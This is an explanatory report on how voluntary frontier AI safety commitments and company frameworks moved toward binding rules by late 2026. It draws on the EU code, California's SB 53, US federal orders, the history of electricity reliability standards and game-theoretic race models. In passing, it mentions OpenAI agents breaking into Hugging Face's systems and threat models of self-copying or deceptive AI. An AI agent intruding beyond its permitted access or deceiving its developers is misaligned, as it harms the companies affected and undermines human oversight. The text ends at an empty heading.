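# From Voluntary Industry Standards to a Binding Common Safety Standard for Frontier AI

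## Frontier AI safety rules as they stood in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves how to check their models for severe dangers and what to do about any they find. By December 2026 the European Union and three US states had written parts of that practice into binding rules for frontier developers, while the US federal government still relied on developers' promises. Much of the debate that year was about whether one common standard should replace this mixture, and what kind of standard it should be.

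The most advanced AI models keep changing, so every rule for frontier AI has to define which models it covers. When seven companies made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, they limited most of them to models more powerful than any then released, a group that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Legislators have since preferred measurable criteria. Most US state bills use the amount of computation used in training, often alongside a spending or revenue test, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The EU sets a lower computing threshold and can also designate models below it.

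### One requirement, from promise to law

A single safety requirement can take several legal and practical forms, and people in this debate often conflate them. An example is the requirement that developers test a model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes and no law directly enforces. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the commitments that companies made on this subject that year. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models (attack their own systems in search of weaknesses) and to give significant attention to the ways a model could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development". They also agreed to draw on independent experts and to publish reports on the safety tests they ran. They did not agree on a particular test or on a result that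 would stop a release, so a company whose model did badly could release it anyway and claim, with some justification, to have kept its word.

A safety framework goes further. In it, a developer sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a stated danger level. Under OpenAI's framework in force in late 2025, a model reached the "High" level for biology if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A framework like this sets a threshold and a consequence, but the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the safeguards and may revise the document.

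A safety standard here means a written specification precise enough for someone outside the company to check. For the biological test, it would have to specify who takes part, which tasks they attempt, whether the model's refusals are switched off, and how much better than an unaided group they may do before the model counts as dangerous. Company frameworks are mostly less precise than this and rely heavily on words like "meaningful" and "significantly". Microsoft defended this choice in its own framework, arguing that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. That is a fair point about the science, but it leaves an outside checker with few definite criteria to apply.

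A safety standard is binding if breaching it brings a legal penalty or the loss of access to a market. A fully binding standard would be a law that prescribes a test for biological risk and forbids the release of any model that fails it. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, goes about halfway by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own biological threshold therefore breaks state law, but it still chooses where to set that threshold.

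### What a safety framework contains

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when the evaluation organisation METR updated its comparison of them, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ a good deal in length and seriousness, but most set out the same steps.

They start from risk categories. For each one, the developer describes a plausible route from the model to a catastrophe, called a threat model. The most common categories are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could let models speed up their own development. Some companies add models that copy themselves across servers, or models that deceive their developers. Cohere instead lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

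Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, or danger levels. Anthropic had two for weapons of mass destruction, each with a matching set of required safeguards. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. It reached the higher one if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Other companies set their biological thresholds differently. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, referred to a person with only introductory biology experience, while Google DeepMind asked whether a model would add to the expected harm, at severe scale, from actors with low to medium resources. The same model could plausibly cross one company's threshold but not another's.

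Developers run evaluations to measure a model's abilities: question sets marked against expert answers, trials in which novices attempt a task with the model's help, or tasks that the model attempts alone. Nine frameworks gave some schedule for these evaluations, but only seven included a commitment to draw out the model's full abilities during the test. This commitment matters because a test in which the model refuses every dangerous question reveals little about what a determined user could get out of it after finding a way round the refusals.

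A model that reaches a danger level triggers two sorts of protection. All twelve companies described safeguards on use, such as limits on access or measures to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Eleven also described security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for some form of accountability, inside the company or with outsiders. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal safety advisory group reviewed and approved the threat models. All twelve frameworks also provided for their own revision.

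### From the first promises to the accord of 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made their voluntary commitments on July 21, 2023 (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more companies followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

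One of the promises AI companies made to the White House was to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* reported in 2024 that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for discussion and joint action on AI safety. The Forum is an industry body with no legal power over its members.

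The first company safety frameworks appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. The summit made publishing a framework the normal way for frontier developers to explain their approach to safety, and lawmakers soon took up the idea.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In the United States, California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed in 2026. All three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). More demanding bills failed. California's governor had earlier vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.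 CSIS concluded that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. On that reading, the states made existing industry practice legally binding but mostly did not require safer models than companies would produce by following their own documents.

Federal policy moved the other way for a time. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, though nobody undid the voluntary commitments. His administration also renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

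In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, a restricted release. The White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release, and the director of the National Economic Council publicly described a process in which models would be released only after their developers had "proven" them safe. CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers whose models it tests before release.

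The White House issued a milder order on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models count. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

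Those classified tests measured only hacking skill. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at biology would fall outside the order, so biological testing still depended on the companies, CAISI's agreements and whatever state law required.

The order does not let the government require approval before a model's release, and a company that declines to take part breaks no rule in it. In practice, though, the federal approach may not be fully voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) remarks that a Senate bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

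The companies also made proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on the day of the order. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the main difference was that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do the evaluating, while the White House had put the NSA in charge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still praised the order. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made a proposal in July.

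The next federal step followed an accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accident prompted new calls for rules. On September 29 Trump received the industry's leaders, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, staff with the authority to enforce those controls, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. The document also circulates as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's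 preferred name for AI.

The six companies and the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, set deadlines at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. Because the standards are internal, they could also differ from company to company.

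The political situation may change before the documents do. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. Several frontier AI bills are already in draft.

### What the dispute is about

Nearly all the proposals of 2026 combine answers to three questions, and it helps to keep them apart.

Each company, a body set up by the industry, an agency such as CAISI, or a legislature could write the standard for the biological test. OpenAI and the White House agreed on much else, but their dispute over the NSA was about who should write standards.

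A company's promise can become a legal duty immediately, after a trial period, or only once testers trust the test. Different parts of a promise can become binding at different times. California's law, for example, already requires companies to have a framework, but the framework's content remains open.

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress could make a federal biological test a floor, which would let California set a stricter standard, or a ceiling, which would prevent it from doing so. People who want the same test can still disagree about which it should be.

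There are four main positions on these questions. Some people want to start with an industry-run standards body and let its rules become law later. Others want Congress to replace state laws with one federal standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would do this and also create a power to block dangerous models. A third group wants government to set the rules but leave states free to go further, and the three main bills before Congress in December would all let stronger state laws stand. A fourth group opposes a single binding standard for now and prefers self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, takes this position and welcomes the September accord.

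## How an industry standard becomes law

An industry safety practice becomes law only when a legislator, agency official, government buyer or judge acts on it. Until then, companies have no legal duty to follow it, even if the whole industry has done so for years. Each of these officials can make a different part of the practice enforceable against different companies.

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a common sequence. Individual companies write internal policies, then companies and governments agree on broad goals. The workable parts become normal practice, and binding rules follow if too few companies comply. Aviation safety developed this way over decades. Wildeford supports voluntary commitments as a start but doubts there will be as much time with AI, because the technology moves faster and the first serious failure could be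 too large to learn from. How long the last step takes also depends on whether the legal route requires a new statute.

### Statutes that copy industry practice

Legislators can take a practice that leading companies already follow, write it into a bill as a duty, and name an official to enforce it. Once the bill passes, every company within its scope must follow the practice, including those that never adopted it. California did this with SB 53. Developers had been publishing safety frameworks for two years when the state made publication compulsory and gave its attorney general the power to sue.

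The legislature still has to decide how much of the industry's practice to copy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US banks made up the economic scenarios against which they tested their own finances, according to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept the tests but required banks to use baseline, adverse and severely adverse scenarios supplied by the Federal Reserve. Banks could still use their own models to estimate the damage, but they no longer chose the scenarios, which were the most important part of the test. California lets AI developers make the equivalent choice, which is the danger level at which safeguards apply.

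### Incorporation by reference

A US agency can make a private standard binding without copying its text into a rule. A rule on ladders, for example, might require every ladder to meet a particular edition of a private body's ladder standard, and that edition then has the same force as the rest of the rule. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Federal law permits it by treating material as published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, if the material is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Register's director approves.

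The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use privately developed "voluntary consensus standards" instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget explains how to comply in *OMB Circular A-119* (2016). An agency that uses its own standard instead must report why. The body that develops a consensus standard must be open to interested parties, offer due process and appeals, and keep any single interest from dominating its decisions. It must decide by general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

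A standard that frontier developers wrote among themselves, for instance in the Frontier Model Forum, would probably fail that last condition. The statutory preference would then not apply, but an agency could still use the standard, because the circular allows other widely used standards where no suitable consensus standard exists.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out the procedure:

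1. The agency proposes a rule. In the preamble it summarises the standard and explains how interested people can get hold of it.
2. After public comment, the agency writes the final rule, which must use the words "incorporated by reference", give the standard's exact title, date and edition, and state that it is a requirement.
3. The agency files a copy with the Office of the Federal Register and asks for approval at least 20 working days before it submits the rule for publication.
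4. The director answers within 20 working days of receiving a complete request.

Once the rule takes effect, anyone who breaches the standard breaches the rule, and the agency can punish the breach like any other.

None of this gives an agency new power. It still needs a statute that lets it regulate the subject, and the lack of one for frontier AI is the main obstacle at the federal level. CAISI can write a test for biological risk, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot make the test binding on them.

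If Congress gave an agency that power, the agency might find some parts of a standard easier to adopt than others. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies that methods of measurement and testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. It also prefers standards that set a required result and let companies choose how to reach it. Under that advice, the agency could write a method for running the biological test into a rule fairly easily, but it would need much more justification for the score at which a model fails.

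### European harmonised standards and the AI Act's code

In the EU, a standard can be formally voluntary but very inconvenient to ignore. The legislature writes a general requirement into law, and the European Commission then asks one of the EU's three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to work out the technical detail. Committees that include many industry experts draft the standard. The Commission then checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

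From that point the document is a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may depart from the standard, but must then prove by its own means that it meets the law.

Article 40 of the AI Act extends this arrangement to both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Standards take years to write, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill the gap. Independent experts drafted the code under the Commission's AI Office, with comments from developers, academics and civil society groups. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's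 category for the most capable models, may rely on the code to show that they comply.

A developer that follows the code has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give. Article 56 lets the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have issued common rules itself, which probably gave developers a reason to take part in the drafting.

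The gap has lasted longer than planned. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the first AI standards by April 2025, and the committees missed the date. The request covered high-risk systems anyway, not general-purpose models. In mid-2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) still described a frontier developer's options in the EU as following the code or proving equivalent compliance some other way, so the code, a stopgap, was serving as the EU's working standard for frontier models.

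### Purchasing conditions and negligence suits

A government can also require companies to meet a standard when they sell to it. The agency writes the standard into the contract, and a seller who doesn't comply risks losing the contract and paying damages. This often needs no new statute, and the 1995 Act's preference for consensus standards covers purchasing as well as regulation. But the duty binds only companies that sell to the government, and only for what they sell it. A developer could in principle sell the government a model with strong safeguards and release a version with weaker ones to everyone else.

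When an injured person sues a developer for negligence, the court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Evidence of what other developers do helps answer that question. Wildeford, drawing on a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, argues that voluntary commitments can gain legal weight this way without legislation. Once experts generally regard a precaution as sensible and many companies take it, a company that skipped it would have to explain why.

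The standard is only evidence, however, so a company can follow it and still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Negligence law can therefore demand more than common practice, but nobody learns how much more until a court has decided a case, which is a serious weakness when the harm is a catastrophe.

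### Regulator approval: the case of US electricity

A legislature can authorise a private body to write rules that become binding once a public regulator approves them. US securities brokers have long worked under such an arrangement, and the electricity industry borrowed heavily from it. The electricity industry's move from voluntary guides to million-dollar fines is unusually well documented.

In the early 1960s, US utilities followed operating guides written by an informal industry committee. On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The industry responded in June 1968 by founding the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which maintained common criteria for running the grid. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust,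 2025), compliance then relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

NERC itself came to think this was not enough. NERC's *Milestones*, a chronology, records that its board first called for mandatory compliance in 1992. After two large blackouts in the West in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards, which made those standards enforceable against them by contract. In 1997 a panel NERC had set up and a Department of Energy task force both concluded that the rules had to be enforceable because the electricity market was becoming more competitive. NERC's board approved draft legislation in February 1999. Several bills in Congress included it, but none passed.

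On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power in a blackout that cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly. Ontario had made the standards enforceable in May 2002, but it shared a grid with American companies that still followed them voluntarily, and it lost power too.

NERC's older documents mixed "shall" with "should". By November 2004 NERC had turned them into 90 standards that an outsider could measure. In February 2005 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, used its existing powers to take a partial step toward making the standards binding. Transmission companies' terms of service required "Good Utility Practice", and FERC declared that this phrase included compliance with the new standards, according to FMLink's *FERC requires compliance with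 new reliability standards* (2005).

The Energy Policy Act became law on August 8, 2005, and included NERC's draft almost word for word. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in July 2006. In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, and these became enforceable on June 18, 2007. It held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information, and ordered changes to 56 of the 83 it had approved.

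NERC writes the standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. According to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*, a team of specialists drafts a standard, and ten groups representing the industry and its larger customers vote on it. Members of the public can comment but not vote. A draft that wins a large enough majority, normally two-thirds, goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

FERC cannot edit the text of a standard, but it can order NERC to write one on a particular subject or to repair an existing one. It issued 819 such instructions between January 2007 and March 2016. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, though it may not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. It has interpreted "due weight" to mean that NERC must still justify every proposal.

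The industry vote was the weak point. In 2007 NERC told FERC that it could write most standards within 12 months, but the average was nearly 22. After three years it had responded to only about 15 percent of FERC's instructions on the original set of standards. In one project, industry ballots had delayed a change indefinitely. In March 2010 FERC ordered NERC to fix its procedures. When the normal process fails to satisfy a FERC order, NERC's board can now hold a new vote that needs only 60 percent approval, or have NERC's managers prepare a draft.

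**Penalties.** NERC and six regional organisations audit the companies that own, operate or use the grid. There are usually between 1,200 and 1,400 of these companies, though recently there have been more than 1,800. The auditors can fine a company that breaks a standard, but they must notify FERC, which has 30 days to review the fine. FERC can also impose penalties itself. The maximum was originally $1 million per violation per day, and FERC raised it to $1,584,648 in 2025. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

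At first NERC documented trivial lapses as thoroughly as serious ones. With more than 1,200 violations reported in 2008, a backlog soon built up, and in October 2009 NERC bundled 564 proposed penalties into one filing. It has since begun treating low-risk violations more lightly. FERC has accepted much of this change but has repeatedly refused to let NERC report less about these violations.

**Effect on reliability.** It is hard to tell how much mandatory standards improved the grid's reliability. Trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout and several earlier ones. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, report that no such contact has set off a cascading outage since the new law, though they say this may be "sheer luck". The worst tree-related outage of the period, in 2007, cut off power to about 40,000 customers. Huntoon, an energy lawyer who has represented large power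 companies, concludes that mandatory standards have had little measurable impact and could prevent relatively few outages in any case.

These two accounts can be reconciled. The standards don't cover the local lines that bring power to homes, so they can't prevent outages that start there. They do address cascading blackouts, but these are so rare that two decades without a repeat of 2003 is weak evidence that the standards work. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) found that outages on the transmission system were becoming shorter and less severe. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC's next edition found further improvements but also a shrinking margin for error. However, NERC also writes the standards, and no comparable American grid kept them voluntary to serve as a comparison.

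The timetable may be more instructive for frontier AI than the outage figures. The electricity industry had legislative text ready in 1999, but Congress enacted it only six years later, after a major blackout. By then NERC had almost forty years of operating practice to draw on, whereas AI developers in December 2026 had about three years' experience with safety frameworks.

### The framework duty, from company policy to statute

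The duty to publish and follow a safety framework went from one company's policy to a state law in two years. The duty became harder to avoid, but its wording did not become stricter in every respect.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. That was a strong promise, but the company could rewrite it. Ayobami notes that in a later version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or approached a danger level without adequate protection.

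At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a common set of safety commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model, a commitment that now covered many more companies than before. They also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Wildeford, writing from Paris in February 2025, noted new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 and an updated one from Google DeepMind.

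Achieving this breadth meant giving up precision, because each company could decide for itself what "intolerable" meant. Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario whose risk Meta could not mitigate. A model that made an attack much easier without being indispensable to it would fall below that level. Ayobami objects that such phrases leave too much to interpretation, and suggests that regulators define each level by listing specific tasks a model can perform.

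The EU's code, published in July 2025, restored some of the detail. Signatories must have a framework in place before they put a model on the market. Zhang and colleagues explain that the framework should define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that none of the developer's current models has reached. It should also estimate when the developer's models will go beyond the highest tier. The developer also sets "trigger points" for further evaluations during a model's life. The code keeps a version of the commitment to stop, since signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

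The code is weaker on publication, however. Signatories give the full framework to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The duty to have a framework is also indirect, because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, while the framework requirement comes from the code. A developer can legally decline to sign the code if it can show equivalent compliance in another way.

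SB 53, which followed that September, imposed the duty directly. Since January 1, 2026, a large developer has faced civil penalties if it fails to publish a framework or to follow it. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. If it significantly changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. SB 53 was the first document in the sequence to let a public official take a company to court for ignoring its own framework.

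California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and the decision to release a model. The law did not adopt the promise to stop, so it has no rule against releasing a model above a threshold. A company must obey such a rule if its own framework includes one, but the law adds very little if the framework says only that the company "may" pause.

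The arrangement also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises, because they risk a penalty for breaking them. Zhang and colleagues note that developers in New York must "describe in detail" how they will test for catastrophic risk. Legislators there may have had this incentive in mind. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. If the state accepts general descriptions, it will mostly enforce companies' promises to have a process.

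### Public access and outdated text

Private bodies can usually charge for their standards, and many fund their work this way. Once a standard has legal force, the people it binds may have to buy a copy to find out what the law requires.

European judges have moved towards free access to harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation writes it. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two nonprofit groups asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court overruled the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in access because the standards were part of the law. The judgment left open whether such standards can remain under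 copyright.

American courts have reached a similar practical result on differing legal grounds. In *Veeck v Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that a man could post the building codes of two Texas towns online, because a model code becomes law when a town enacts it. In 2023 another appeals court allowed the group Public.Resource.Org to post standards that agencies had incorporated by reference, in a case brought by standards bodies. It treated the posting as fair use, an exception to copyright, and did not decide whether the standards were still under copyright.

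Agencies have less definite guidance. Petitioners asked the Office of the Federal Register to define "reasonably available", but the office's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) instead requires agencies to discuss availability in each rule. The Office of Management and Budget suggests that agencies consider whether a standards body will offer free read-only access during the comment period and what a copy costs. An unfavorable answer to one of these questions is not supposed to rule a standard out.

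Keeping frontier AI tests secret may sometimes be safer than publishing them. A complete public test for biological risk could list the tasks a weapon-maker needs help with, and developers could train their models on its questions. The government's classified hacking tests under the June 2026 order avoid both problems, but officials use the results only to decide which models qualify for a voluntary scheme. If officials attached penalties to a secret test, they would have to explain how a company could know in advance what the law required.

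Incorporated standards can also become outdated. When a US agency incorporates a standard, it approves only one edition. If the standards body improves the text, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its rule. The agency could not adopt all future editions in advance, and doing so would also raise constitutional doubts about handing lawmaking to a private body. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, or sooner if technology or safety requires it. If a rule had adopted the best industry practice of September 2023, its first regular review would only recently have come due.

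SB 53 largely avoids this problem because the detailed rules are in frameworks that developers can revise at any time. These frameworks can keep pace with the technology, but only because the companies that must follow them also update them. The statute's own definitions can still become outdated. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to them each year, and the legislature will have to pass any change.

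## Why many want the same standard for every company

A company that writes its own safety rules can also loosen them, and it is most tempted to do so when a competitor is about to overtake it. Supporters of common rules disagree about who should write them, but most share this worry. Safety work takes a developer time and money, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so each company may do less than it would if it could count on its rivals to do as much.

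### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a similar model. Each can choose care, which means finishing its safety tests and safeguards first, or speed. The figures here are invented and stand for profit in any unit:

- If both make the same choice, they split the market and each takes in 10.
- Care costs a company 2.
- A company that chooses speed while the other chooses care takes customers worth 4 from it.
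- Each company that chooses speed makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would turn the public against both companies, so each choice of speed costs both of them 3 on average.

| | B chooses care | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses care** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 1, B earns 11 |
| **A chooses speed** | A earns 11, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B is careful, A earns 11 by being fast and 8 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 4 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore earns 3 more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose speed and earn 4, although both would have earned 8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has to be reckless or mistaken to reach this outcome. The table also leaves out the harm to everyone else.

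A fine for choosing speed changes the outcome if a company expects it to cost more than 3. With a certain fine of 4, speed earns A only 7 against a careful rival and nothing against a fast one, so care is better in both cases. If regulators catch only half of the violations, the fine has to exceed 6, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 30. The necessary fine also grows with the market. If the faster company could take customers worth 8 instead of 4, speed would earn 7 more than care before any fine, and a company would still choose speed despite a fine of 4. A law with a fixed maximum fine could therefore stop deterring companies as AI revenue grows.

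Each company could also promise to be careful as long as the other is, and both could let an auditor check every release. Over seven rounds of releases, each company earns 56 if both are careful. If A cheats and B discovers it after one round, A earns 11 in that round and 4 in each of the other six, or 35 in total. A would have to hide its cheating for more than four rounds to earn more than it would by being careful. Without the auditor, the promise changes the numbers in the table only through the damage to a company's reputation if someone finds out it cheated. Even an audited promise fails if a single release could decide the whole contest, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

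### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A single release decides the race, and the winner either succeeds or causes a disaster.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger μ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

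In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε × *s* × *e*/μ. The cost is the extra danger in races the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in *n*, so this cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

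*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if μ is at least *e* × *n*. With two teams and μ and *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity brings these figures down to zero and 60 percent. A rule that held every team to 0.9 would leave each one's chance of winning where it was and cut the danger to 10 percent.

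More competitors usually mean more danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent when μ is 5.

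Less intuitively, information about capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the danger is zero if nobody knows any team's capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. The danger rises because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In the model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 1, the danger is 42 percent with public knowledge and 56 percent with private.

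This result suggests a problem with laws that only require disclosure. Published test results help companies see how close their rivals are, which could intensify a race unless the law also sets a required level of safety. But the model only loosely resembles the real industry, where developers release one AI system after another, several can prosper at once, and customers or courts can punish a careless one. The model shows how sensible teams could end up in a race they would all rather avoid, but its percentages are not estimates of any real danger.

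### When companies can cooperate unaided

Not every competition is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make it easier for companies to be careful without a regulator. One is trust that the others will be careful too. The other four each change one payoff in the table: a bigger reward when both are careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that is fast alone, and a worse result when both are fast.

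Suppose customers distrust rushed models, so that a company that is fast alone earns 7 instead of 11. A now earns more by being careful if B is careful (8 against 7), but still earns more by being fast if B is fast (4 against 1), so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A puts the chance that B will be careful at *p*, it expects to earn 1 + 7*p* by being careful and 4 + 3*p* by being fast, so care is better if *p* is above 75 percent. In a market like this, a believable promise could be enough, without a fine. The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest for precautions that are expensive and that customers can't see.

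### What companies did with their promises

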